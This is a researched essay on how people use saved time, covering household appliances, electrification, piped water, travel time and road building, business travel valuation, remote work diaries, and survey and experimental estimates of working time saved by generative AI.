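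Evidence from other countries gives more support to the idea that appliances helped women take paid work. Cavalcanti and Tavares, in *Assessing the Engines of Liberation*, compared countries and found that more women did paid work where appliances were cheaper relative to other goods, after accounting for men's incomes. But the link could also run the other way, since women with jobs have more money and less time, and so more reason to buy appliances. The development-economics site Ideas for India describes a rival view that changing social norms and new kinds of jobs drew women into work. Ramey cites another possible explanation from Albanesi and Olivetti, who point to better maternal medicine and infant formula. They estimate that breastfeeding takes 14 to 17 hours a week in a baby's first year, close to the 17 hours that a baby added in the diaries of the 1920s.

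Bittman, Rice and Wajcman's *Appliances and their impact* (2004) looked directly at how appliance owners spend their time, using a 1997 Australian survey that collected time diaries and a list of each household's equipment. Women in households with a given appliance rarely did less unpaid work than women without it, and sometimes did more. Gershuny objected in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that differences between households in one year are not evidence of change over time. A family with several children may buy a tumble dryer because it has a lot of washing, and in a survey the dryer then appears to cause the washing. His objection applies equally to the comparisons of women with and without electricity in the 1920s, but less to Ramey's comparison of the 1920s with 1965.

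In Aguiar and Hurst's figures, women with more than a high school education cut their unpaid work, excluding childcare, by 12.0 hours a week between 1965 and 2003 and added 7.7 hours of paid work. Women with less schooling cut their unpaid work by 11.1 hours but added only 2.0 hours of paid work. If the reduction in housework came first, the more educated women put about 64% of the freed time into paid work and the less educated about 18%. More educated women had access to better jobs, which may fully explain the difference. Women may also have taken jobs first and then cut back on housework as a result.

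### Electricity in South Africa

To find out which came first, researchers need a case where some households got the new technology for reasons unrelated to their work plans. After apartheid ended, South Africa's electricity utility connected millions of poor households to the grid. *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman, 2010) studied the program in rural KwaZulu-Natal, where almost 80% of households had cooked with wood. South Africans who gathered firewood, mostly women, spent about two working days a week on it.

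The utility did not choose communities at random, so Dinkelman used the slope of the land to isolate the effect of electricity. Power lines cost less to build on flat ground, so flatter places were more likely to be connected early. If slope affects jobs only through electrification, extra employment growth in flatter places must be due to electricity. Dinkelman estimated that electrification raised women's employment by 9.5 percentage points between 1996 and 2001. Women's wages appeared to fall, as they would if more women were looking for work.

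Saved time probably explains only part of the rise in women's employment. Men did little of the cooking, but their employment rose too, and Dinkelman could not statistically distinguish their increase from women's. Electricity also lets people earn money at home, for example by selling refrigerated food or charging neighbors' phones.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020) reworked the analysis in *Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* and found that slope was related to employment even in places without electricity. Slope also affects roads, which make jobs easier to reach. It predicts electrification only weakly, which makes the 9.5-point estimate unreliable even if the other problems are minor. Dinkelman's separate comparison of districts over time largely agreed with her main result, but it used small samples.

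Dinkelman, Collinson and colleagues (2024), in *Leaping or creeping up the energy ladder?*, followed villages in another part of rural South Africa for 15 years. It took 4 to 14 years after the grid arrived for half of households to own appliances such as stoves, refrigerators and televisions. Even an almost sevenfold rise in income would not have sped this up much. Households with a public-sector worker bought appliances sooner than others on similar incomes, probably because a steady wage made it easier to borrow. If adoption was as slow in KwaZulu-Natal, any rise in employment there within five years was largely due to lights, kettles and hotplates.

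### Piped water in Tangier

An experiment in Tangier, Morocco, gives a cleaner answer. In *Happiness on Tap*, Devoto, Duflo and colleagues (2011) offered randomly chosen homeowners without a private water connection a simpler way to buy one with an interest-free loan. Of those offered, 69% accepted, even though every household could already use free public taps, often close to home.

The water connections saved households a lot of time, which they spent on leisure and social life rather than productive work. They did this even though they had a new loan to repay, which gave them a reason to earn more. Within six months they reported being substantially happier. The connections did not improve their health but did reduce conflict over water, both within families and between neighbors.

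One difference between the two cases is that electricity can power a small business, while a tap frees time but doesn't give its owner anything to sell. The loan also didn't create jobs for women in Tangier, so a woman who wanted to use her free time for paid work faced the same labor market as before. Expectations of housework may matter too. Dinkelman expected electricity to lead women to do more paid work, because a family can only eat so many home-cooked meals. In Mokyr's account of the United States, there was no such limit on how clean a home could be.

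### Cleaner cooking fuel

A new stove may not save time in the first place. *Time Use Implication of Clean Cookstoves in Rural Settings in Ghana* (Prah and colleagues, 2020), a randomized trial, compared gas stoves, improved wood-burning stoves and traditional fires. Gas users spent slightly less time on each cooking session, but total cooking time did not differ significantly, mostly because households kept using their old stoves alongside the new ones. Users of either new stove spent more time on economic activities than people who cooked over open fires. Shorter cooking probably doesn't explain this, but less time gathering wood might. *Can Clean Cooking Transitions Reshape Time Allocation and Economic Activity?* (2026), a trial in rural India that ended in March 2026, tested ways to get households to use gas more regularly.

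Sometimes the person who would gain the time doesn't control the money. *Fuelling the Engines of Liberation with Cleaner Cooking Fuel*, a study of a government program that switched households to gas, suggests families had been slow to switch on their own because the wife got most of the benefits, while the husband usually paid. The switch gave women more say in household decisions. The researchers think the time saved also helped women take paid work, but they had no time-use data to check this.

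Studies that last only a few months may also miss slower uses of saved time, since finding a job or starting a business takes longer than visiting a friend. The Tangier households had owned their taps for six months or less when they described their new free time, whereas Dinkelman's census data span five years. Some of the women in Tangier may have found paid work later.

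## Where does time saved on travel go?

Faster travel has mostly given people longer trips, not more free time. The average person in Britain traveled for about an hour a day in the early 1970s and still does, although car ownership has more than doubled since then and governments have spent heavily on roads.

*The Myth of Travel Time Saving* (Metz, 2008) presents the British evidence, which comes from a national survey in which people keep a seven-day travel diary. Over about thirty years from 1972, the distance the average person traveled rose by 60%, but travel time changed little and ended at 385 hours a year. The number of trips was also fairly steady. People still went to work and to the shops about as often, but to places that were farther away.

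The transport researcher Yacov Zahavi argued in the 1970s that people set aside a fairly stable amount of time for travel each day and use any gain in speed to go farther. The physicist Cesare Marchetti later made a similar argument about cities throughout history, and many writers now call this daily travel time, about an hour, Marchetti's constant. With an hour a day for commuting, someone who walks at 3 miles an hour can live a mile and a half from work, and someone who drives at 30 can live 15 miles away.

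According to Metz's *Breaks in trend* (2019), distance stopped growing around 2000, at about 7,000 miles a year, while travel time stayed close to an hour a day. The Department for Transport's *National Travel Survey 2025* (2026) gives 5,605 miles a year and 56 minutes a day. Both figures are lower than in 2024, but the survey's new digital-first approach may explain part of the fall.

### What a stable average can hide

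Metz used the stable hour of daily travel to criticize how British governments justified road building. Savings in travel time made up about 80% of the estimated benefits of major road schemes, and Britain had spent around £100 billion on roads in twenty years. If travelers had kept the time they saved, their travel diaries should show it. A commuter who saved five minutes each way would cut her yearly travel time by about a tenth, but Metz could find no study that had looked for such a drop. He concluded that the savings are temporary because, within months or years, people use the extra speed to reach more distant jobs, homes and shops.

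But traffic was growing anyway, so people might have spent longer on the road without the new capacity. Metz replied that annual road spending had varied between £3.5 billion and £6.4 billion with no visible effect on travel time. This reply is weak because roads last for decades and one year's spending changes the network only slightly.

Allsop (2011), in *Discounting small time savings will favour big schemes*, questioned whether a stable average travel time justifies no longer counting time savings as a benefit. A commuter who uses a ten-minute saving to take a better job farther away presumably prefers the job to the time, so the value of the ten minutes is a minimum estimate of her gain. Metz had considered this defense and answered that extra distance also brings accidents and pollution, and that each extra choice is worth less than the last. Britain's Competition Commission, for example,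 thought shoppers needed a third supermarket within a 15-minute drive but not a fourth.

Travel time also varies a great deal from person to person. *TTB or not TTB, that is the question* (Mokhtarian and Chen, 2004) reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant except, perhaps, at the most aggregate level. It depends strongly on income, gender, employment and car ownership. It also differs between countries. Metz cites American surveys in which average travel time rose by about two minutes a day every year from 1983 to 2001, a total of more than half an hour, although there were only four surveys and each covered a single day. *Seventy Minutes Plus or Minus 10* (Ahmed and Stopher, 2014) reviewed four decades of research and found the data and methods too different to compare studies.

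The national average can therefore stay steady even if one commuter spends her saved ten minutes in bed while her neighbor moves ten minutes farther out. The British diaries are good evidence that the population as a whole did not cut its travel time, but they don't show how any one traveler responded to a faster train.

### New roads fill up

If travelers spend saved time on more travel, traffic should grow when a new road opens, an effect transport planners call induced traffic. In 1994 SACTRA, a committee that advised the British government, concluded that drivers might use about half of the time saved for extra travel in the short term, and more, perhaps all, in the long term. Forecasts for individual roads often assumed much less. Planners of a bypass around the English town of Newbury allowed for at most 10% induced traffic. Five years after the road opened, traffic was up to twice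 what they had predicted.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, estimated how much new highways increase traffic in American cities. Governments build roads where they expect traffic, so to isolate the effect of the roads, Duranton and Turner used a 1947 plan for the interstate network, among other things, much as Dinkelman used the slope of the land in South Africa. Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020), who re-examined the result for differences between places in *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?*, give Duranton and Turner's estimate as 1.03. A city that adds 10% to its interstate highways gets about 10% more traffic, and journeys take as long as before.

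City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*, which argues against widening highways, reports similar ratios for Europe and Japan. But induced traffic is weaker evidence about how individuals use saved time than about how roads fill. Duranton and Turner found that some of the extra driving came from existing residents, and the rest from commercial vehicles and new residents. Trucks and newcomers can fill a road even if existing residents don't spend all the time they save on more driving.

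### The cost-saving approach

Before they build a road or railway, governments compare its cost with its benefits, so they have to put a value on the time it saves. Time saved on business trips matters most per mile. Such trips made up 13% of British car and van mileage but about a third of the time benefits from better roads, according to Wardman, Batley and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Business Travel Time Savings be Valued?*

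Since the 1960s, most governments that publish guidance have used the cost-saving approach, which values an hour of business travel at what it costs to employ the traveler:

V = w + c

Here w is the gross hourly wage and c is the other hourly cost of employing someone, such as pension contributions. If a consultant costs her firm £40 an hour, a train that saves her an hour is worth £40 per trip.

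Dekker, Batley and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the Value of Travel Time*, list six assumptions behind this approach. The two most relevant here are that all the saved time goes into work and that the traveler gets no work done on the way. The approach therefore sets the reinvestment share at 100%, as many AI growth forecasts do. Both assumptions are reasonable for a bus driver, who cannot do other work while driving and whose employer pays for every hour. They are much less reasonable for a consultant who works on a laptop during the trip and uses the saved time to get home earlier.

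### Hensher's formula

The transport economist David Hensher dropped both assumptions in the 1970s. Wardman and colleagues give the usual version of his formula, which Fowkes, Marks and Nash wrote down in 1986:

V = (1 − r − pq) × MPL + MPF + (1 − r) × VW + r × VL

- V is the value of an hour saved on a business trip.
- r is the share of the saved time that the traveler takes as leisure.
- p is the share of the saved time in which she would have been working on the way.
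- q is how productive that work is compared with work at her usual workplace.
- MPL, the marginal product of labor, is the value of what she produces in an extra hour of work. In practice, researchers use her wage plus employment costs.
- MPF is the value of any extra output because she is less tired from traveling.
- VW is how much more she values an hour at work than an hour of travel, apart from her pay.
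- VL is how much more she values an hour of leisure than an hour of travel.

The first term gives the employer's main gain. It subtracts from each saved hour the time the traveler takes as leisure and the work she would have done on the train anyway. If r, p, MPF and VW are all zero, only MPL remains, which is the cost-saving approach.

For example, a 2009 study of British business travelers on trains found that r was 0.52, p was 0.41 and q was 0.97. An hour of work was worth £39.09, and an hour of leisure was worth £17.80 more than an hour on the train. Wardman and colleagues leave out MPF, which is hard to measure. In their preferred version they also set VW to zero, because they think people on average don't mind whether they are traveling for work or at their desks.

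If a faster train saves a traveler an hour, she takes 31 minutes of it as leisure. On the slower train she would have worked for about 25 minutes of that hour, and she needs about 24 minutes in the office to do the same work. That leaves 5 minutes, or 8% of the hour, for extra work.

V = 0.08 × £39.09 + 0.52 × £17.80 = £12.47

The saved hour is worth about a third of the £39.09 that the cost-saving approach would assign to it, and the traveler's own free time makes up about three quarters of that smaller value. (The total uses the unrounded reinvestment share, 0.0823.) Someone who asked her only how much of the hour she took as leisure would put the reinvestment share at 48%, about six times the correct figure.

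### What travelers did with the time

Wardman and colleagues collected eleven studies from seven countries. In the studies with direct questions about saved time, the share taken as leisure ranged from 28% among New Zealand drivers to about 85% among Swedish air and bus travelers. This share tended to be higher on long trips, which often begin before or end after office hours.

Most of the studies measured p less well, because they estimated the share of the whole journey that people spent working, not the share of the saved time. A traveler who finishes her work twenty minutes before the train arrives loses no work if the trip becomes twenty minutes shorter. The table covers studies that estimated p for the saved time, and its last column applies 1 − r − pq to their figures.

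| Business travelers | r | p | q | Net extra work per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, car, 2002 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 42 minutes |
| Switzerland, car, 2003 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 8 minutes less work |
| Britain, rail, 2009 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 5 minutes |
| Britain, rail, 2014–15, faster services | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 15 minutes |
| Britain, rail, 2014–15, slower services | 0.56 | 0.09 | 1.04 | 21 minutes |

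The Swiss study had only 62 respondents, and its negative result means that travelers would lose more work during the trip than they would gain afterwards. The last two rows come from Britain's most recent national study, described in *Worthwhile Use of Travel Time and Applications in the United Kingdom* (Dekker, Stead and Batley, 2020). The leisure share barely changed between the two British studies, but p fell from 0.41 to 0.16 or less, even though more travelers were using laptops and phones for work. People seem able to say roughly how much of a trip they spend working, but their answers about its last few minutes are much less stable.

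Employers had trouble with the question too. In the same national study, they reported that staff worked for 7% of the time on car trips, yet said that 40% of any time saved would otherwise have been working time. Dekker, Stead and Batley suspect that some employers thought they were being asked whether the saved time would become work. An error in the questionnaire also kept these questions out of the main survey of employees, so the British figures for 2014–15 come from a smaller group.

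All these shares describe the short run. Once a faster train is routine, an employer may book a second meeting or expect staff back at the office. Wardman and colleagues think it is critical to find out whether r falls toward zero over time. If it did, the traveler in the 2009 example would do 36 minutes of extra work per hour saved, and the value of that hour would rise to £23.54.

The British government ultimately valued business travelers' time through a study that asked people what their company would pay for a quicker trip, rather than using either method. It had left Hensher's formula out of the study's scope. The average was £18.23 an hour, compared with £28.27 under the cost-saving approach. The lower values became official guidance in 2017, which reduced the estimated benefits of transport projects by around 10% overall.

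The lower figure fits a reinvestment share well below 100%, but it doesn't measure that share. In three older studies, companies or their staff were willing to pay slightly more, on average, than the cost-saving value. A firm might do so to avoid a hotel bill or to keep its employees happy, even if they spent the saved time at home. Hensher's formula also implies that people who can work while traveling should put a lower value on saving time, but the 2014–15 study did not find this.

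### Does a shorter commute mean more paid work?

Workers normally commute in their own time, so they decide what to do with any time saved. They could work longer, but there is also reason to expect shorter workdays. A commute takes the same time however long the workday is, so someone who travels two hours to reach her job has good reason to stay late once she is there, and perhaps to come in on fewer days. A shorter trip weakens both incentives, so her total hours could rise or fall.

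People with demanding jobs may also accept long commutes to get them, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Gutiérrez-i-Puigarnau and van Ommeren (2010), in *Labour supply and commuting*, avoided this problem by using German survey data from 1997 to 2007 to study changes in distance caused by the employer, such as an office move. Longer commutes slightly raised daily and weekly hours but had no effect on the number of days worked. The effect was stronger for women but still small. If it also works in reverse, people whose commutes get shorter do slightly less paid work and use the saved time for other things.

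Gimenez-Nadal and Molina (2014), in *Commuting Time and Labour Supply in the Netherlands*, found a similar pattern in Dutch time diaries from 2000 and 2005. Paid work rose with commuting time until the commute reached 3.22 hours a day, and then fell. Few people travel that long, so for nearly everyone a shorter commute went with less paid work. The study compared workers with similar recorded characteristics, which controls for differences between workers less well than the German study's method, because two people of the same age and schooling can differ in ambition. Both studies concern people who still traveled to work. Someone who starts working from home saves the whole trip and no longer needs a long workday to make the trip worthwhile.

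## What did remote workers do with the commute they no longer made?

Remote workers say they spend about 40% of their saved commuting time working, but time diaries show no such increase in paid work. In American and British diaries from after the pandemic, women who worked at home did about as much paid work that day as women at a workplace, and men who worked at home did about 20 minutes less than men at a workplace. Most of the saved time went to sleep, housework and leisure.

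### What workers told researchers

The 40% figure comes from *Time Savings when Working from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2023), which uses surveys of full-time workers in 27 countries from mid-2021 and early 2022. Nearly 19,000 respondents had worked mainly from home at some point during the pandemic. They gave the length of their usual commute, then divided the time they saved among six uses, in percentages that had to add up to 100.

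Remote workers saved an average of 72 minutes of commuting for each day they worked at home, with country averages ranging from 51 minutes in Serbia to 102 in China. They spent 40% of that time on their main job or a second job, 34% on leisure and 11% on looking after children or other relatives. The remaining 15% went to home improvement, chores and shopping. The share spent on jobs was 53% in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan but 31% in Germany.

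Americans who worked remotely saved 55 minutes by not commuting. They put 42% of that time (about 23 minutes) into jobs, 35% (19 minutes) into leisure and 8% (4 minutes) into caregiving. *60 Million Fewer Commuting Hours per Day* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2020), which used an earlier American survey, found that 35% of the time saved went to people's main jobs.

How people used the time they saved depended more on whether they had young children than on whether they were men or women. Compared with similar women who had no children under 14 at home, women with young children spent 11.4 more minutes of the time saved each day on caregiving, and men with young children spent 9 more. Men spent only 2.4 more minutes on their jobs than women did.

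Taken literally, these answers mean that an American who works at home all week puts in almost two extra hours, close to 5% of a 40-hour week.

### What the diaries recorded

Liberty Street Economics' *What Have Workers Done with the Time Freed up by Commuting Less?* (2022), by economists at the New York Fed and Duke University, uses American Time Use Survey diaries to compare states where commuting fell a lot in 2020 with states where it fell less. Where employed people commuted less, they also did substantially less paid work, because extra work at home made up for only part of the drop in work elsewhere. Leisure and sleep rose. Younger people spent more time on exercise, social events and eating out, while older people did more childcare, cooking and repairs.

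The pandemic probably distorted these results. An hour less commuting went with 2.3 more hours of leisure alone or with household members, more than a canceled commute can free. States where commuting fell sharply were probably also places where people had stopped going out and businesses had less work to offer.

Pabilonia and Vernon (2025), in *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time?*, compared diaries from 2017–18 with diaries from 2023–24. In the earlier period, fully remote employees did 0.7 to 0.9 hours less paid work on an average day than employees who worked on site. By 2023–24 the two groups did about the same amount, because remote employees worked longer than before and on-site employees worked less. Some of this is probably due to a change in who works remotely. Only 2–3% of employees were fully remote in 2017–18, and many of them worked part-time.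 By 2023–24, 10% of male employees and 14% of female employees were fully remote.

On a day worked at home in 2023–24, Americans spent about 55 minutes less commuting than people at a workplace. Men at home did 0.3 hours less paid work than men at a workplace, did 0.3 hours more housework and caregiving, and had more leisure. Women at home did about as much paid work as women at a workplace and 0.4 hours more housework and caregiving, but did not have more leisure.

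Remote employees must have moved some of this extra housework from their days off, because over the whole week they did no more housework and caregiving in total than on-site employees. A woman who does her laundry at home on a Wednesday has a freer Saturday, but a diary kept only on Wednesday would show more housework and no gain in leisure.

Other evidence points to a fall in hours among some groups of men. Pabilonia and Vernon cite Makridis, who found that in occupations that people can do entirely from home, working time fell and leisure rose between 2018–19 and 2024, mostly among men, single people and workers without children. In Pabilonia and Vernon's own data, paid work fell by 0.7 hours a day among men with hybrid schedules, who split the week between home and a workplace.

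British diaries show a similar pattern. Foliano, Riley and Brown (2025), in *The Changing Nature of Work*, used 4,386 weekday diaries from November 2022 to March 2025, all from people who did at least four hours of paid work that day. They compared people who worked at home for at least four hours with everyone else in the sample, adjusting for occupation, income, age, schooling and family. The table compares their results with the British answers to Aksoy and colleagues' survey, converted from percentages into minutes.

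| Change on a day worked at home, in minutes | Survey answers, 2021–22 | Men's diaries, 2022–25 | Women's diaries, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | −73 | −66 | −55 |
| Paid work | +28 | −21 | −5 |
| Leisure, including television, fitness and social media | +28 | +18 | +24 |
| Chores | +10 | +26 | +23 |
| Caregiving | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Sleep and rest | Not asked | +36 | +20 |
| Washing, dressing and other personal care | Not asked | −3 | −12 |

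The diary figures come from separate estimates, so they do not add up exactly to zero. The five-minute fall in women's paid work is too small to distinguish from no change. The two methods agree on caregiving and roughly on travel, but differ by 49 minutes a day on men's paid work.

### Why surveys and diaries disagree

The wording of the survey question probably explains much of the gap. Aksoy and colleagues asked people how they spent the time they saved by not commuting, not whether they worked more over the whole day. A woman with a 55-minute daily commute might start work 25 minutes earlier at home and stop 45 minutes earlier. She could truthfully answer that 45% of the saved time goes to her job, although she works 20 minutes less. The New York Fed analysis suggests this explanation, and later diaries are consistent with it.

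Respondents also could not report working less, since every answer had to be a percentage between 0 and 100. The six options did not include sleep, although it took more of British men's time than any other use. Someone who spent most of the old commute in bed had to choose a category that did not fit, which would inflate the shares of the listed categories.

Memory is another likely source of error. In the first round of the survey, respondents had to recall commutes from 2019 and then judge how their days had changed. Some may also have wanted to seem hardworking. Pabilonia and Vernon prefer diaries because they reduce both problems.

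Diaries can still miscount work, because people mix paid work with other activities on days at home. Pabilonia and Vernon found that people split their work into more separate spells on those days. People may leave very short spells, such as answering one email while dinner cooks, out of their diaries and so appear to work less than they do. But diaries can also overstate work, because they count any time when work was the main activity, even if the worker had the television on. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

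The studies also covered different people. Aksoy and colleagues surveyed only full-time workers, and their samples lean toward the well educated, very strongly in middle-income countries. The American diaries include part-timers, but the New York Fed economists found similar results when they looked only at full-time employees.

A more serious weakness is that employees who want a shorter day may look for remote jobs, and one-day diaries make it hard to separate this preference from the effect of working at home. Pabilonia and Vernon ran a statistical check for such hidden differences and concluded that they did not explain the main results.

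Finally, the surveys date from the pandemic, when people had fewer places to go and may have worked more because they had little else to do. Pabilonia and Vernon cite one pandemic diary study, by Restrepo and Zeballos, which found that people who mostly worked at home worked substantially longer. The New York Fed economists found the opposite in the same national survey, so lockdowns alone cannot explain the gap between the surveys and the diaries. The diaries from 2022 onward are a better guide to ordinary conditions, and they suggest that little or none of the saved commuting time becomes paid work.

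The diaries also fit the German study of commuting distance, in which longer commutes slightly raised working hours.

### Longer hours without more output

Even when people work longer at home, they may not produce more. Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2023), in *Work from Home and Productivity*, used company records to study more than 10,000 professionals at an Indian IT services firm. The records run from April 2019 to August 2020 (IZA, *Working from home may hurt productivity*), so they cover the same people before and after the company sent them home in March 2020.

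Employees at this company worked longer hours, including 18% more outside normal business hours, but their output fell slightly, so output per hour fell by 8% to 19%. They spent more time on coordination and meetings and had fewer hours of uninterrupted work. An employee could have accurately told a survey that she spent her old commute time working, even though the company got no extra output from it.

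The study has no comparison group because everyone went home at once, at the start of a pandemic. Some of the loss may come from the sudden change and the strain of those months. The company also moved from full-time office work to full-time remote work, while most people who work from home today have a hybrid schedule.

### Shorter hours with the same output

A randomized trial at the Chinese travel company Trip.com tested a hybrid schedule directly. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, describe how the company took 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance and let those with odd-numbered birthdays work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays. Those with even-numbered birthdays stayed in the office. The trial ran from August 2021 to January 2022, when Shanghai had so few COVID cases that office staff worked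 without masks or distancing. (Liang is Trip.com's co-founder and chairman.)

Hybrid work had no detectable effect on performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or on the amount of code engineers wrote. It cut the share of employees who quit during the trial from 7.2% to 4.8%.

The published article doesn't cover working hours, but an earlier version, *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out* (2022), does. Over the two eligible days, employees in the hybrid group spent 6.4 fewer hours in the office than the others and 3.4 more hours logged in to the company's network from home. In a small survey, staff said they were logged in for about 75% of the time they worked at home, so Bloom and colleagues converted the 3.4 hours into 4.5 hours of work. That leaves a shortfall of 1.9 hours a week, of which employees made up about a quarter of an hour on other days.

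Most of the hybrid group used only one of their two home days, so they worked almost two hours less on a typical day at home. They also saved an average daily commute of 80 minutes. The group took about three fewer days off a year, as some could work from home when they were mildly ill or waiting for a delivery. Those three extra days would make up for at most a third of the lost hours.

The estimate of hours is rough. If staff were logged in for only 53% of their working time at home, the 1.9-hour shortfall would disappear. Time in the office also includes lunch and chatting, so some of the 6.4 hours were not work.

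The output measures also have limits. Trip.com staff worked about 8.6 hours a day, so a net loss of 1.65 hours is about 4% of their week. The test on computer code could rule out only a change of 10% or more, so it would not have detected a 4% drop. The hybrid group wrote an estimated 4.4% more code, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

If hours did fall and output did not, employees either worked faster at home or gave up office time that had produced little. Bloom and colleagues favor the first explanation, citing an earlier experiment in which the company's call-center staff took fewer breaks at home and handled more calls per minute. Either way, employees gained free time and the employer lost no measurable output.

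### Leisure during the workday

Working at home also changes when people take their leisure. Trip.com employees mentioned going to the dentist, picking up children from school and exercising during the day, then catching up on work in the evening or on weekends. The company's records support these accounts, showing that the hybrid group sent more messages outside core hours and logged in from home more often on weekends and office days.

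The British diaries let people record up to five other activities alongside their main one. On days at home, men reported about 20 more minutes of leisure while working than men at a workplace did, and women about 17 more. This resembles on-the-job leisure, and for men it comes on top of the 21-minute fall in paid work. The lost work may be less than 20 minutes, since people can work at full speed with music or sport on in the background.

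British home workers were less likely than others to be working between 8 and 10 in the morning or around lunchtime, and more likely to be working between 4 and 5 in the afternoon. In the United States, Pabilonia and Vernon found that women at home did the same amount of paid work as women on site, but spread it over a workday about 35 minutes longer, measured from the start of their first spell of work to the end of their last. They spent the extra time on other activities. Americans at home also finished about half an hour later than people at a workplace, though they did less evening work than home workers had before the pandemic.

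Foliano and colleagues asked people to rate how much they enjoyed each activity and, in the two latest rounds, how productive each spell of work had been. People enjoyed working at home no more than working elsewhere, and rated themselves slightly less productive at home. The researchers conclude that people keep working from home mainly to avoid commuting and to arrange their day as they like.

### Remote work in 2025 and 2026

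Remote work has persisted since those diaries. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), 35% of employed Americans did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked in 2025. The figure was 38% for women and 31% for men. Among people aged 25 and over, it was 51% for those with at least a bachelor's degree and 19% for those who had only finished high school.

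Fortune (2025) reported that men's share fell from 34% to 29% in 2024 while women's held steady, so the 2025 figure for men is a partial recovery. A two-point change may not mean much, however, because the 2025 survey interviewed only about 6,100 people and a government shutdown left a six-week gap in the fall. In Britain, the share of workday diaries with any work at home stayed around 35% from late 2022 and reached 40% in March 2025.

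Americans now do about a fifth of their working hours at home, according to Pabilonia and Vernon. Each day at home saves 55 minutes of commuting, so the average worker, including those who never work remotely, saves a little under an hour a week. Aksoy and colleagues had predicted a saving of about an hour a week after the pandemic across the 27 countries they studied.

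## How much working time does generative AI save?

By American workers' own estimates, generative AI saved 2.17% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 52 minutes of a 40-hour week averaged over everyone with a job. People who had used AI in the past week saved about two hours, and the average counts everyone else as saving nothing. Experiments suggest that people tend to overestimate such savings, and some of the time saved is later spent checking and correcting the AI's work, often by somebody else.

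### The quarterly American survey

Bick and colleagues estimate that generative AI saves 2.17% of all work hours. Every quarter, they ask AI users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, and they count non-users as saving no time.

| Quarter | Share of all US work hours saved |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 (the November survey) | 1.41% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.62% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.81% |
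| Q3 2025 | 1.75% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.00% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.16% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.17% |

The total time saved rose by about half in a year and a half, mostly because more people started using AI. According to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, the share of employed adults who had used it for work in the past week grew from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If users and non-users work similar hours, saving 2.17% of all work hours means saving about 5.5% of users' hours, close to the 5.4% that users reported in the original November 2024 results.

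Surprisingly, savings per user have barely moved even though the tools have improved a lot. The questionnaire's cap at "more than 4" hours may hide large gains among heavy users. Newer users may also do less with AI than early ones did. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. In the second quarter of 2026, people used AI during 6.3% of all work hours and reported saving about 20 minutes for each hour of use.

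Estimates for single industries are much less reliable. In administrative, support and waste services, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI saved 1.27% of work hours in one quarter and 3.49% in the next. The jump probably reflects a small sample more than a change in how people work.

Korean workers reported smaller savings in Suh and Oh's 2025 survey. AI users saved 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged across all workers. About half of the users reported almost no change, a small group saved more than 20%, and some took longer with AI.

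### A few people with very large savings

The U.S. Census Bureau asked a similar question in March 2026. Its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work, and that 70% of this group had used it in the past week. That is about 39% of all workers, the same as in the St. Louis Fed data, although the Census Bureau defines AI more broadly and includes voice recognition.

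| Weekly saving reported to the Census Bureau | Share of last week's users |
|---|---|
| AI took extra time | 3% |
| None | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

The average saving is about two hours per user, using the middle of each range and six hours for the top group. This is close to Bick and colleagues' result, but most users saved less than the average.

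The savings look far more concentrated in *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a Northeastern University survey of 20,275 workers from June to August 2026. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and saved at least an hour a week. More than half did not use it regularly, so the typical worker saved nothing. Among people with graduate degrees, 59% saved at least an hour, compared with 20% of high school graduates.

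The Northeastern and Census figures are hard to reconcile. In the Census data, 15% of people who had used AI in the previous week, or about 6% of all workers, saved more than four hours. Northeastern found a larger share than that saving at least eight. AI use may have grown between March and the summer, and the two surveys worded their questions differently, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap.

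Northeastern's sampling may explain more of it. The sample is large but not random. The researchers recruited people online, set quotas for age, gender and race in each state, and weighted the answers to match the population on those traits, education and type of area. Weighting cannot correct for traits they did not record. If people who take online surveys are keener on AI than others of the same age and education, a larger sample would not remove the bias. A minority probably does save most of the time, since the Census and Korean results also show many users saving little, but the 9% figure may well be too high.

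### Can people judge their own speed?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether AI saves programmers time. It was run by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

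The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

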